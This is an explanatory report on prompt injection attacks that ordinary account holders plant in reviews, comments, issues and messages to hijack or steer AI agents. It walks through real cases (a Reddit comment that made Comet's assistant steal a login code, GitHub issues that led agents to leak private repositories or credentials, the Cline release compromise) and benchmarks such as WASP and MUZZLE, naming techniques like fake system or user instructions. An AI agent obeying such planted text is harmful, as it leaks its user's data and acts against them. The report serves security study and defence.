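# Attacks on AI agents through user-generated content

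## What an account holder can write and why agents act on it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a user's task by reading content and taking actions such as clicking, writing or buying. A person might ask one to order a bow tie, summarise the day's email or find the cause of a software bug. The agent has to read text that strangers wrote for any of these tasks, such as product reviews, seller listings, forum comments or incoming messages. This is user-generated content, which the service's operator did not write and does not vouch for.

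Some strangers write content to influence the AI agents that read it. They may want an agent to send them private data, post something under its user's name, or pick their product over a rival's. An account-holder attacker has only the powers of an ordinary registered user, seller or sender, but a review or message can be enough to make the agent comply. The attacker has not broken into the website, cannot tamper with the network, and has no access to the model or the agent's instructions.

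### The agent loop

Agents work in a loop, which Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) reduce to four lines of pseudocode for web agents in *Position*. The program observes the page. It passes the model the user's goal, the history and the new observation, and the model returns an action. The program executes the action, adds the observation and action to the history, and repeats the cycle until the task is done.

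Agents observe pages in different ways. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* gives the model screenshots along with the page's structure, including its forms and its accessibility tree (the outline that browsers supply to screen readers). A customer review appears in both the screenshots and the structure.

The model's context is everything it receives for one decision. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the context grows in OpenAI's coding agent. When the model outputs a tool call, such as a command to run, the surrounding program performs it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, so a comment that the agent read at step three is still in the context at step thirty unless the program has shortened the history.

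In the bow tie example, the user types one sentence, and the agent searches the shop, opens a product and gets back a page with forty reviews. The model must then choose its next action based on a context that contains the user's sentence and forty paragraphs written by strangers. Piet and colleagues object that the attacker's text arrives just as the model decides what to click, type or submit. The agent also often acts with the user's authority. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, for example, describes a browser agent that works through the user's existing logins.

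### Why labels do not settle who is speaking

Developers try to label the different kinds of text in a prompt. In OpenAI's interface, Bolin explains, each item has a role that signals how much weight it should have, in descending order system, developer, user and assistant. In Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the program returns screenshots and other tool results inside a message with the user role, in blocks that identify them as tool results. But the model reads these labels as part of the same stream of text they are meant to divide.

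In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases, and attackers used to insert commands into those queries through web forms. Parameterised queries fixed that by ensuring that the database engine never interprets a visitor's input as a command. A language model has no equivalent protection, because it only predicts the next token (a small unit of text) from all the text so far. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score a CV. If the candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it, the model may treat that sentence as part of the recruiter's request.

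In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models internally distinguish user text from tool output. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on identical passages with different role labels, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the labels. Then they gave the models text that was written like a user's message but labelled as tool output. In three of the models, the probes assigned a probability of roughly 79 to 88 percent to its being user text, which showed that the models' internal sense of role depended mostly on the text's style rather than its label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where this role confusion was lowest to 70 percent where it was highest.

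The same paper separates two reasons why a model might ignore a planted command. It might perceive that the command came from a web page and has no authority, or it might recognise a familiar attack from training. Only the first would protect it against attacks it hasn't seen before.

*ASIDE* (2025) proposes a way to build the separation between instructions and data into the model itself. Ordinary models represent a word by the same vector whether it belongs to an instruction or to data. The ASIDE architecture rotates the vectors for data, which makes it easier for the model to avoid treating data as instructions. This still relies on the model's judgement, so it is weaker than the separation a parameterised query gives a database.

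Training has still helped a great deal. Researchers measure progress by the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker achieves the goal the study defines. Anthropic reports that, before further safeguards, 17.6 percent of the attacks that reached the model succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, and 3.8 percent succeeded against the newer Opus 5. With classifiers that scan web content and check actions, no attack succeeded against Opus 5, and 0.3 percent succeeded against Claude Fable 5. Whether the planted text reaches the model, which is called exposure, matters because an agent sometimes finishes its task without opening the page that contains the text.

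These rates are low, but they don't guarantee safety, and someone who can post for free can try often. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) write that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while they and their defences rely on the current class of language models. OpenAI similarly called a complete solution unlikely and compared the problem to scams and social engineering on the web (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

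### Indirect prompt injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. At first, people who studied it assumed that the attacker was the person typing. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) was the first to describe how an attacker can plant instructions where the model will read them, without talking to the model, and named this indirect prompt injection. The agent follows the planted instructions instead of its user, who may not know they exist.

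"Not What You've Signed Up For", a 2023 paper, demonstrated indirect prompt injection on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4. Bing Chat's sidebar in the Edge browser could read the page a user had open, and instructions written on that page affected the model even when the user could not see them. The paper argues that processing text retrieved from outside is like running code supplied by a stranger.

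Greshake and colleagues also classified the ways of delivering an injection. In passive delivery, the attacker publishes something, such as a social media post, and waits for a search to retrieve it. In active delivery, the attacker sends the text to the victim, such as in an email that an assistant will process. Neither method requires the attacker to control a website. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines the attacker as a third party, neither the user nor the AI, and does not specify how much power that third party has.

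### The powers and limits of an ordinary account

Piet and colleagues assume the attacker is a third party to the website: a commenter, reviewer, seller, advertiser, forum user or bug reporter. They treat website owners as trusted, reasoning that attacking their own users would hurt their reputation. Account holders are a slightly narrower group than these third parties.

Such an attacker can:

- write text in whatever fields the service offers, such as a review, a comment, an item description or a message;
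- on some services, add images, links or simple formatting;
- choose the place and the time, for instance a product that many people are about to ask their agents for;
- open more accounts and post again.

The same attacker cannot:

- run scripts in the page;
- change the layout, so a review stays where the site puts reviews;
- edit what other people posted;
- serve each visitor a different page, which rules out showing harmless text to human moderators and hostile text to agents.

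Account holders mostly supply words. In *Prismata*, Villa, Tan and their co-authors (2026) identified 90,408 instances of third-party content, including advertisements and embedded posts, in a sample of 5,664 web pages. Only 1.2 percent of these instances contained anything that an agent could click or fill in. An account holder who wants a message sent or a password changed therefore needs the agent to use the site's own controls.

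Four cases put pressure on the two lists.

A marketplace seller controls more than a reviewer does, including the item's title, photographs and price. The seller still counts as an account holder, because all of this content passes through the marketplace's template and the seller cannot change a rival's listing. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, studied almost exactly this kind of attacker, who can write only the content attached to one item and knows nothing about the user. The planted text told the agent to keep that item in focus, connect it with whatever the agent knew about the user, and offer help with the next steps. GPT-5 was the assistant, and six other model set-ups played the user in three test environments. Compared with neutral content, the planted text made the simulated users more likely to accept the item in all 18 combinations of user set-up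 and environment, by an average of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in the three environments. The item always met the user's core requirements, and simulated shoppers may give in more easily than human ones, but the attack needed only a seller's ordinary permissions. A seller who lures agents to a shop on the seller's own domain is not an account holder in this sense, because the seller owns that site.

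On a wiki, any account can rewrite what others wrote, so the rule about other people's posts doesn't hold there. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes early attacks that only required editing a Wikipedia article to include instructions for visiting agents, which often obeyed. The wiki editor still counts as an account holder, because every account can edit and the next editor can undo the change. The rule should be that the attacker has no more power over other people's text than any other user has.

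Only some advertisers fit the definition. A seller who buys a sponsored listing, which is a normal listing moved up the page for a fee, stays within the limits. A buyer of display advertisements falls outside the definition because they have two powers from the second list. They can include scripts in the advertisement, and they can often choose who sees it. Villa and Tan point out that sites confine these scripts to sandboxed frames, which are separate documents with restricted access to the host page.

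A stranger who sends an email needs no account on any service that the victim uses and can write something different to every recipient. But the sender controls only that message, not the rest of the mailbox, so an ordinary sender belongs with the account holders. OpenAI prints part of a 2025 example that outside researchers reported. The email posed as a follow-up about restructuring materials and claimed that the recipient's assistant was authorised to look up an employee's name and address and submit them to what it called a compliance system. When the user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails in depth, the attack worked in half of the tests.

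Two kinds of attacker are stronger than an account holder. A site-owner attacker controls the whole website, including its code, layout and server responses. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) examined seven browsers with built-in agents and found that in the least restrictive ones, a malicious site could steal data from other sites after a successful injection. A man-in-the-middle attacker can read or change data as it travels between the site, the agent and the model.

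### Cross-site prompting

Stored cross-site scripting is an earlier version of this problem. An attacker types a script into a comment field, and a careless site saves it and sends it out with the page. Every visitor's browser then runs the script as if the site had written it, so the script can do whatever the visitor can do there. The attacker only needs to be able to post a comment on an honest site, and visitors are exposed without doing anything unusual.

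Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the agent counterpart. Researchers at the security firm sent an Instagram user a direct message containing instructions for an agent. When the user asked a browser agent to summarise the Instagram page or the latest message, the agent followed those instructions and collected contact names or snippets of other messages. It then sent them to the attacker, in one variant through the Instagram chat itself. Sending private data to a place the attacker can read is called exfiltration. Trail of Bits expects the same problem on any site that displays other users' content, including Reddit, LinkedIn, Slack, GitHub and Wikipedia.

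Villa and Tan call this class of attack cross-site prompting. A third party places an injection on a benign site to manipulate a visitor's agent, typically using features the site already offers, such as replies, direct messages or account settings.

The analogy with malicious scripts does not extend to the defences. A site can neutralise a script because code has a fixed grammar. Software called a sanitiser removes or converts the characters that would make a browser execute a comment, so the comment appears as plain text. An injection is already plain text, with no special characters to remove, and a sentence that commands an agent uses the same words as one that advises a shopper. Villa and Tan conclude that no filter can give provable security here without censoring all content. David C makes the same point about lists of banned phrases, since an attacker can keep rewording a command.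 The other classic defence, a sandboxed frame, does not work either, because the model reads the frame's text in the same context as everything else.

A comment can harm an agent even when the site is working properly and shows the comment as text. Whether it does depends on the agent that reads it. By contrast, a site that lets a comment run as script has a bug, which its developers can fix for every visitor at once.

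### Hijacking and steering

Hijacking, one of two different results an attacker can aim for when writing a review, makes the agent take actions outside the task its user gave it. In Villa and Tan's example, Alice asks her agent to order the best-reviewed bow from a shop, and a review on the product page instructs the agent to post her credit card details as a reply, although her request didn't call for replying to anyone.

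Steering changes the outcome of the user's task without adding any action outside it. In an example from Piet and colleagues, a user wants a watch from a well-known brand, but a seller's planted text gets the agent to buy a copy from a less reputable brand. The agent searches, compares and pays, all of which the user asked for.

They liken hijacking to running an attacker's code inside a program, and steering to changing one value that the program uses. A rule that forbids the agent to post replies during a purchase would have protected Alice's card from hijacking. No such rule would prevent the steering in the watch example, because the agent needs permission to buy a watch.

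The two differ in what the agent does, not in whether the planted text contains a command. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the seller gave the agent explicit instructions, but the agent only recommended, explained and offered help, so this was steering. Text without a command can also steer an agent, as an ordinary fake review does, and researchers disagree about whether that counts as an attack on the agent.

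## Comments that hijacked deployed agents: Comet on Reddit and coding agents on GitHub

Security researchers have hijacked agents already in use using only a comment or a bug report, and at least one real attacker appears to have done the same. The best-documented cases involve a browser assistant that read Reddit and coding agents that read GitHub.

### A Reddit comment that fetched a login code

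Comet, a web browser made by the AI search company Perplexity, has a built-in assistant that can open pages, click and type. Brave, which makes a competing browser and was developing a similar assistant, tested Comet in July 2025. Chaikin and Sahib published the results in *Agentic Browser Security* on 20 August.

In their demonstration, a user opens a Reddit post and clicks the button that asks the assistant to summarise the page. A comment under the post contains instructions for the assistant, hidden behind a spoiler tag that covers the text until someone clicks on it. The assistant carries out the remaining steps without any further action from the user.

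| Step | What allowed it |
|---|---|
| The attacker posts the comment | Reddit lets any registered user comment and use spoiler tags |
| The comment reaches the model | Comet sent part of the page to the model without separating it from the user's request |
| The assistant opens the user's Perplexity account page and reads the email address | It could leave Reddit and use the user's login on another site |
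| It enters that address on Perplexity's login page, and Perplexity emails a one-time code | A dot added to the end of the domain name made it count as a different site, where the user's existing login did not apply |
| It opens Gmail and reads the code | The user was logged in to Gmail, and Comet let the assistant read mail during a summary |
| It replies to the comment with the email address and the code | It could post on Reddit as the user without asking for confirmation |

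The attacker reads the reply and logs in to the victim's Perplexity account. One-time codes usually expire quickly, so a real attacker would have to watch the thread closely or write a program to do so.

Browsers normally use the same-origin policy to stop a script on one site from reading what another site shows the user. The policy had no effect here because no script read data from another site. The assistant visited each site as the user could have done, and carried what it read in its context. Chaikin and Sahib argue that a browser should ask the user before any sensitive action and grant only the permissions a task needs. Summarising a Reddit post, for example, doesn't require reading email or posting replies.

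Their report describes a proof of concept and no actual victims. It does establish that an ordinary Reddit account was enough.

### What the earlier audit of Comet had found

Perplexity already knew about this kind of attack. Before launching Comet, it had hired Trail of Bits to test the assistant. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, published in February 2026, describes exploits from April 2025. Each one sent the user's Gmail messages to the attacker's server after the user asked for a summary of a page that the attacker controlled. The exploits combined four techniques:

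- **Summarisation instructions:** the page claimed that summarising it required certain steps, such as collecting pieces of the text from other addresses.
- **Fake security mechanisms:** the page claimed that the agent had to pass a check, such as a CAPTCHA (a test meant to tell people from bots).
- **Fake system instructions:** the text imitated a message from the software that runs the agent.
- **Fake user requests:** the text imitated a message from the user, in one case granting permission to share personal information.

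All four techniques rely on wording, and anyone with an account could have posted the summarisation instructions, fake system instructions or fake user request as a comment almost unchanged. A fake security mechanism works better when the attacker controls the page, because a commenter can claim that a check exists but cannot block the page until the agent passes it. One of Trail of Bits' pages sent the agent to a "validator", which took the Gmail data and then reported with 98 percent confidence that the content was safe. An attacker needs to run a server to produce that response.

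In several of the exploits, the attacker's server also redirected the agent from a harmless-looking address to Gmail, so the agent opened the mailbox while apparently fetching part of an article. The server then collected the stolen messages. Brave's comment needed no such server, because it named Gmail openly and used a Reddit reply to deliver the data. Owning a page therefore made the theft easier to disguise, but wasn't necessary to make Comet's assistant steal data.

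The audit did not test comments, so any claim about whether its techniques would have worked in one is a judgement. Trail of Bits separately tested unnamed browsers by planting instructions in gists, which are text files that any GitHub user can publish. One gist redefined "summarise" so that a request for a summary would trigger the attacker's instructions. Another got an agent to say that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. Attacks are easier in a gist than in a comment because a gist takes up most of its page and has no other users' posts around it.

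The audit also shows that small details can determine whether an attack works, so one failed attempt is little evidence that the next will fail. One exploit contained a fake warning that the agent risked being shut down for poor performance, and the testers had accidentally misspelled several words in it. When they corrected the spelling, the agent recognised the warning as fraudulent and ignored it.

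### What Perplexity changed

Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, says in the audit report that Trail of Bits helped the company find and close these gaps before launch, and that Trail of Bits' method now informs Perplexity's continuing tests. Comet launched on 9 July 2025, but on 25 July Brave found that a planted Reddit comment could still direct the assistant to the user's mailbox.

Perplexity made a first fix within two days of Brave's report, but Brave found it incomplete the next day. By 13 August the attack appeared to be blocked. After publishing, Brave added that further testing showed Perplexity had still not fully blocked this kind of attack. PPC Land quotes Perplexity's head of communications saying the vulnerability "is fixed". Both statements could be true if Perplexity blocked the particular attack but not variations of it.

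In October 2025 Brave reported one such variation, according to PPC Land. When a user took a screenshot of an image and asked Comet about it, text in the image too faint for people to notice could give the assistant instructions. Perplexity's security team wrote that month that prompt injection remained unsolved across the industry. The company later introduced BrowseSafe, a defence for browser agents that The Decoder links to Brave's original finding. According to ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*, it also gave users a visible record of where the assistant clicks and scrolls. That record helps a user who is watching, but someone who asks for a summary usually wants to do something else while the assistant reads.

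### A public issue that exposed private repositories

GitHub stores software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. On most public repositories, anyone with an account can open an issue to report a bug or make a request, or open a pull request to propose a change to the code. Developers increasingly ask agents to read issues and pull requests.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) demonstrated an attack on this arrangement. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect models to outside services, and GitHub's MCP server lets an agent read and write on GitHub for its user. The researchers set up a test account with a public repository for a Pacman game and several private repositories, then opened an issue in the public repository.

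The issue claimed that the project's author deserved more recognition and asked for a section about the author, based on the descriptions in all their other repositories. When the owner asked the agent, Claude 4 Opus running in the Claude Desktop app, to look at the open issues, it also read the private repositories. It then put what it found in a pull request on the game's public repository. The leaked details included the names of private projects and the test user's salary and plan to move to South America.

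By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to approve each tool call, so an attentive user could have stopped the leak. But Invariant Labs says many people choose "Always Allow" and stop checking. The leak also depended on the agent's access to private repositories. The user had connected the whole account, although the request concerned only one repository.

Invariant Labs, which sells tools for securing agents, says that GitHub cannot fix the problem on its servers alone, because the server's code did what it was designed to do. GitHub (2025) later began scanning for secrets, such as access tokens, in the data that agents exchange with public repositories through its MCP server. This blocks leaks of credentials, but the scanner would not recognise a salary or a plan to move abroad as a secret.

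### The Cline compromise

The attack on Cline, an open-source coding agent with more than 5 million installs, did reach the public. On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers set up another agent, based on Claude Opus 4.5, to respond to new issues in its GitHub repository. This second agent ran on GitHub Actions, a service that starts automated jobs when something happens in a repository.

Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, explains how an issue title could lead to control of Cline's releases:

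1. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue. The job copied the issue's title into the agent's prompt, and the agent had permission to run commands.
2. A title could claim that the agent needed to install a helper package before it continued. Installing the package ran the attacker's script, which the model never saw.
3. The script had little direct access to the repository, but it could write to a cache, a store of files that the repository's automated jobs share. By filling the cache with junk, it could make GitHub delete the genuine files, and then put tampered ones in their place.
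4. The job that published Cline's nightly test version would load the tampered files and run them. That job held credentials that could also publish the normal version.

Khan tried the first half of this chain in a copy of the repository, and the agent ran the planted script every time. The same model had resisted more than four in five attacks in Anthropic's tests. Coding agents install packages routinely, which may explain why the agent followed this request.

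Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and sent several reminders, but received no substantive reply and published the details on 9 February. Cline removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes, according to its *Postmortem* (2026), and began replacing its credentials. But it deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which developers download JavaScript packages, and left the exposed one working. The next day an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to hold valid credentials. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had replaced everything.

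On 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a copy of the official advisory, says the only change was a script that also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source AI agent.

#### Confirmed facts and inferences

Cline has confirmed the vulnerable set-up, the failure to delete the right token and the unauthorised release. The evidence that the attack began with an issue title comes mainly from *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026). Bargury used an archive of public GitHub activity to recover a deleted issue, number 8904, that an account called glthub-actions had opened on 28 January. The title was an instruction to the agent to install a package, in wording close to that of Khan's tests. The account closed the issue about five minutes later and changed the title to "user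 error".

The issue appeared 12 days before Khan's article. Khan was warning Cline privately but had tested the attack in a public repository, and Bargury concludes that the attacker probably found the method there.

Three links in the story remain inferences:

- **That issue 8904 worked.** Bargury treats it as the way in, but could not recover the script that it would have run. Khan found signs of tampering in Cline's nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February, which fits the timing. Khan still wrote that the entry point was unclear, although the issue-reading agent was the most obvious one.
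- **That the same person published the package.** Bargury's article attributes both acts to glthub-actions with high confidence. The forensic report in *Claude Code transcript* (2026), a log from the investigation, leaves open whether someone else had obtained the stolen token.
- **That the attacker meant no serious harm.** Bargury infers this from the choice of OpenClaw and from the account's activity on another company's repository, which resembled a hunt for security rewards.

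#### The damage

Developers or their automated systems downloaded the altered version about 4,000 times during the roughly eight hours it was available, according to *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026). The security company StepSecurity's monitoring system flagged the release after 14 minutes, but Cline didn't publish a clean version until that evening (UTC). The incident did not involve Cline's code editor extensions, which most of its users would have updated automatically.

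The advisory rates the severity as low because OpenClaw is legitimate software. Likhith considers it dangerous to install without permission, since it keeps running in the background and can execute commands and read files. Both assessments are reasonable, because the advisory is rating what happened, while Likhith is considering what the software would let an attacker do. The advisory reports no stolen user data, but an attacker could have used the same token to distribute malware.

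### Later cases in 2026

Cline's agent had unusually broad permissions, but similar attacks worked on products from the largest AI companies. In April 2026, Aonan Guan and researchers from Johns Hopkins University described "Comment and Control", an attack that affected Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent, all running on GitHub Actions. SecurityWeek reports that a pull request title made Anthropic's tool run commands, extract credentials and publish them as a security finding. Comments on an issue made Google's tool reveal a full API key.

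Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* points out that the attacker needed no server to collect the stolen credentials, because the agents posted them in comments or added them to the project's files. The attacker also didn't have to wait for a victim to act, because these agents start automatically when someone opens an issue or pull request. By contrast, Comet's user had to click a button and Invariant's test user had to ask about the issues. The automatic start also makes it easy to try again. In the Cline case, Bargury found that glthub-actions had opened and closed several more test issues over the following days.

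A July 2026 case resembles Invariant's demonstration from the previous year. Levi's *GitLost* describes how the security company Noma attacked GitHub's new Agentic Workflows by posting an issue in an organisation's public repository. The agent could also read the organisation's private repositories, and it posted their contents as public comments. Levi calls the attacker "unauthenticated", which must mean without access to the organisation, since opening an issue requires a GitHub account. *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026) found no confirmed use of the flaw outside Noma's test.

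### The platform as the way out

In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison calls three conditions the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. Sites built on user-generated content can supply all three, because the agent reads with its user's permissions, anyone can post, and reply and sharing features let data out.

| Target | Where the attacker wrote | What the agent could reach | How the data got out |
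|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | Reddit comment | Perplexity account and Gmail | Reddit reply |
| Claude with GitHub's MCP server | Issue | Private repositories | Public pull request |
| Cline's issue agent | Issue title (inferred) | Commands on a build machine, then publishing credentials | Attacker's outside server (inferred) |
| Three coding agents on GitHub Actions | Pull request titles, issues and comments | API keys and access tokens | Comments, commits or logs |
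| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Issue | An organisation's private repositories | Public comments |
| Unnamed browser agents | Instagram direct message | Contacts and other messages | Instagram chat, in one variant |

Cline is the exception in the last column because an attacker whose code is already running on a machine can send data anywhere the machine can connect to, without posting it in a reply. Blocking an agent's access to unfamiliar servers is not enough to stop the other attacks. An agent that works on GitHub must be able to contact GitHub, and the stolen data travels over the same connection.

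Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to agents. Once an agent has read a page from one site, it could send requests only to that site, and after reading pages from several sites it could send none. This rule would have stopped Comet's assistant from leaving Reddit to open the user's Perplexity account. It would not have prevented the leaks between GitHub repositories or the leak through Instagram's chat, because in those cases the private data and the channel used to leak it were on the same site. For GitHub, Invariant Labs suggests limiting an agent to one repository per session. That would have protected the private repositories, but it would also prevent legitimate work that spans several projects.

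Sending data out through a public feature is risky for the attacker because other people can see it. A Reddit reply containing a login code is visible to moderators, the victim and anyone else who wants to use the code first. Deleting a post may not remove the evidence, as the recovery of issue 8904 showed. A direct message is more private, and only the victim and the platform could notice it.

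## Posts and issues under test: the WASP benchmark

The Reddit and GitHub cases show that a comment can hijack an agent, but not how often such attacks would succeed. Measuring that requires testing many attacks on many agents under the same conditions. Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) built a public test of this kind at Meta, called *WASP* (Web Agent Security against Prompt injection attacks). The attacker in the test can do roughly what an ordinary account holder can.

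### Why Meta's researchers wanted a new test

WASP's main criticism of earlier tests is that they gave the attacker powers no ordinary user has. In some, the attacker controlled the whole page. In others, the attacker drew coloured text over a page, and their designers did not explain how an outsider could do that on an honest site.

Evtimov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a shop's checkout page. Someone who controls the form fields on that page can collect every visitor's card number without hijacking an agent, because customers and their agents will enter it to buy something. A test that grants such control assumes the site is already compromised, so it is little help in judging what a commenter could do.

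The checkout example is a good reason to test attacks by account holders separately, but it doesn't justify dropping tests of attacks by site owners. Although a malicious shop can take what visitors would give it anyway, it would still need to hijack the agent to reach the user's mailbox or bank.

Evtimov and colleagues also objected to the goals in earlier tests. Some tests counted an attack as successful if the agent printed a harmless phrase. Others set goals such as causing financial harm, which the agent could not carry out in the test. Many of the benchmarks that AI companies used before releasing a model were also private, so outsiders could not compare results.

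### How WASP works

WASP runs on a working copy of GitLab, a site like GitHub where programmers store code and discuss it in issues, and on a working forum modelled on Reddit. Agents can click, post and change settings on both without affecting real users.

The attacker can open issues and comment on the GitLab copy, and can post and comment on the forum. The attacker cannot change the layout, create pop-ups, edit other users' comments or see the agent's internal workings.

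WASP has 21 attacker goals, 12 on GitLab and 9 on the forum, and the researchers checked that each could be achieved with the site's own controls. On GitLab, for example, the attacker may use planted text to try to make the agent delete the user's project or add the attacker's account as an owner. On the forum, one goal is to change the email address on the user's account, which could let the attacker take it over.

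The user's tasks are harmless and easy, such as commenting on an issue or upvoting a post. Each attacker goal appears with two user tasks and two styles of planted text, which makes 84 attacks per agent. The attacker either states the instruction openly or claims that the function the user wants has moved and offers a link whose address contains the instruction. The link suits agents that forget earlier pages but can still see the address of the current one.

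Two features of the design favour the attacker. Each run begins by sending the agent to the page with the planted text, whereas a real attacker cannot be sure that an agent will visit. In the main experiments, the attacker also knows the user's task and can claim that the malicious step is necessary for it. When Evtimov and colleagues removed that knowledge, the share of attacks that Claude 3.7 Sonnet began to follow fell from 50 to 32 percent, and the share it completed fell from 3.6 percent to zero.

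### Starting an attack and finishing it

WASP measures attack success in two ways. First, another language model reads the agent's reasoning and actions and judges whether the planted instructions diverted the agent from the user's task. Second, a fixed rule checks the final state of the site, for instance whether the project has been deleted. Agents began following the planted instructions in 16 to 86 percent of cases, but completed the attacker's goal in only 0 to 17 percent.

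| Agent's model and set-up | Began the attack | Completed it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1, pages labelled as tool output | 85.7% | 16.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, screenshots | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, screenshots | 53.6% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, pages labelled as tool output | 53.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, page text and screenshots | 42.9% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o, page text only | 32.1% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o, page text only, with a warning about instructions in web pages | 16.7% | 0% |

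In one completed attack, the user had asked GPT-4o to upvote a forum post. The attacker had planted text claiming that upvoting had moved to a linked page. The agent followed the link to the account settings, entered the attacker's email address and saved it. By then, the agent was describing the address change as its objective in its written reasoning.

Most attacks failed partway through. Evtimov and colleagues labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand and found that in nearly half of cases, its first action after reading the injection served the attacker. Sometimes it then returned to the user's task, but often it clicked on irrelevant parts of the page while still reasoning about the attacker's goal. The researchers call such failures "security through incompetence" and warn that hijacking could become more effective as agents improve.

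The agents were weak in 2025. With no attack present, the tested set-ups completed between 2 and 21 percent of ordinary tasks on the same two sites. OpenAI's o1 scored highest on those tasks and also completed the most attacks, about one in five of those it began. GPT-4o with screenshots completed one in twelve. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lowest on ordinary tasks and still completed slightly more attacks than GPT-4o, so the two measures are only loosely related. The software around the models also differed, so these results can't isolate the effect of capability.

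### Whether better agents closed the gap

*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested the same gap on agents that control a whole computer. The attacker could write only forum comments, chat messages and shared files. The user asked the agent to install software, change a system setting or set up a project using information found there. The attacker planted text to make the agent damage or leak the user's files.

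The researchers first placed each agent directly on the page with the injection. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 42.9 percent of the attacks, and Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, completed 7.6 percent. Some agents attempted far more attacks than they completed, with attempt rates as high as 92.5 percent. In later runs, where the agent had to find the page by itself, attacks on the newer Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 83 percent of the time.

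That supports the warning in WASP, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had completed under 4 percent of the attacks. But the user's task also mattered. An agent doesn't need to delete a project to post a comment, whereas an extra command among a stranger's installation steps looks like part of the task.

Claude Opus 4.6 was more capable than Opus 4.5, but it also had better defences against injections, and its rate was 50 percent. A more capable agent is more dangerous once hijacked, but training can make it harder to hijack.

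By 2026, training had made WASP's original attack wording mostly ineffective. Villa and Tan ran the attacks on an agent using GPT-5.4 mini, without adding any defence. One of 21 attacks succeeded with one user task, and none of 21 with the other. The agent began to carry out just as few. Agents in 2025 had begun to follow the attacker's instructions but failed to complete them, whereas this one nearly always ignored the planted text.

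The same agent did much worse against pop-ups that imitated advertisements, interacting with them in 64 to 100 percent of trials. An account holder cannot create a pop-up, so those figures do not apply to attacks through comments, but they show that the model's resistance to WASP's wording didn't extend to planted text in general.

### Strengthening the original attacks

Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, wanted to use WASP to test a defence that hides strangers' text from the agent. They found that the original attacks no longer worked on recent models, which would have made any defence look perfect. So they kept WASP's 12 GitLab goals and changed almost everything around them:

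- **The user's task.** WASP had asked the agent to post a fixed comment, which it could do without reading the issue. The new task was to read the issue and choose between two comments depending on whether it mentioned serious data loss.
- **The issue's title.** The default title in WASP was odd and had nothing to do with the text below it. The new titles matched the content.
- **The claimed author.** For nine of the goals, the planted text posed as a note from the user, asking for one more thing before the task.
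- **The wording.** Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rewrote failed attacks after seeing the target's reasoning, for up to five rounds. This produced new text for the other three goals, which were adding a project member, deleting the project and making the user's profile public.

The strengthened attacks succeeded 17 percent of the time (±8 points) against Claude Sonnet 4 with no defence, and 8 percent of the time (±8 points) with the warning prompt from WASP. Twelve goals are too few to say how much the warning helped. Nikolić and colleagues call both figures lower bounds, since a more patient attacker could probably write stronger attacks.

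Anyone with an account could have written all of the new titles and messages. The attacker doesn't control the user's task, but the original task was unusually favorable to the agent, because people who ask an agent to deal with issues generally want it to read them. The rewriting used the target's reasoning, which an attacker could often obtain by running the same model.

### Searching for attacks automatically

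Five rounds of rewriting can test only a few versions of an attack. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole process, including the choice of where to plant the text. The system first runs the target agent on a harmless task and records what passes between the agent and its model. It ranks the places on the site where the agent would see planted text, taking into account the permissions an attacker would need. It then writes an injection for the best place and runs the task again. If the agent saw the text but ignored it, the system rewrites the text, and if the text never reached the model, the system tries another place.

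MUZZLE found 44 attacks that worked from start to finish. They covered four applications (a code platform, a forum, a marketplace and a database tool), ten attacker goals, three models and two kinds of agent software. On the marketplace, planted text made the agent delete competing sellers' listings in three of five runs. In two of five runs, a reply on a marketplace listing led the agent to log in to the separate database tool with the user's stored credentials and delete a table.

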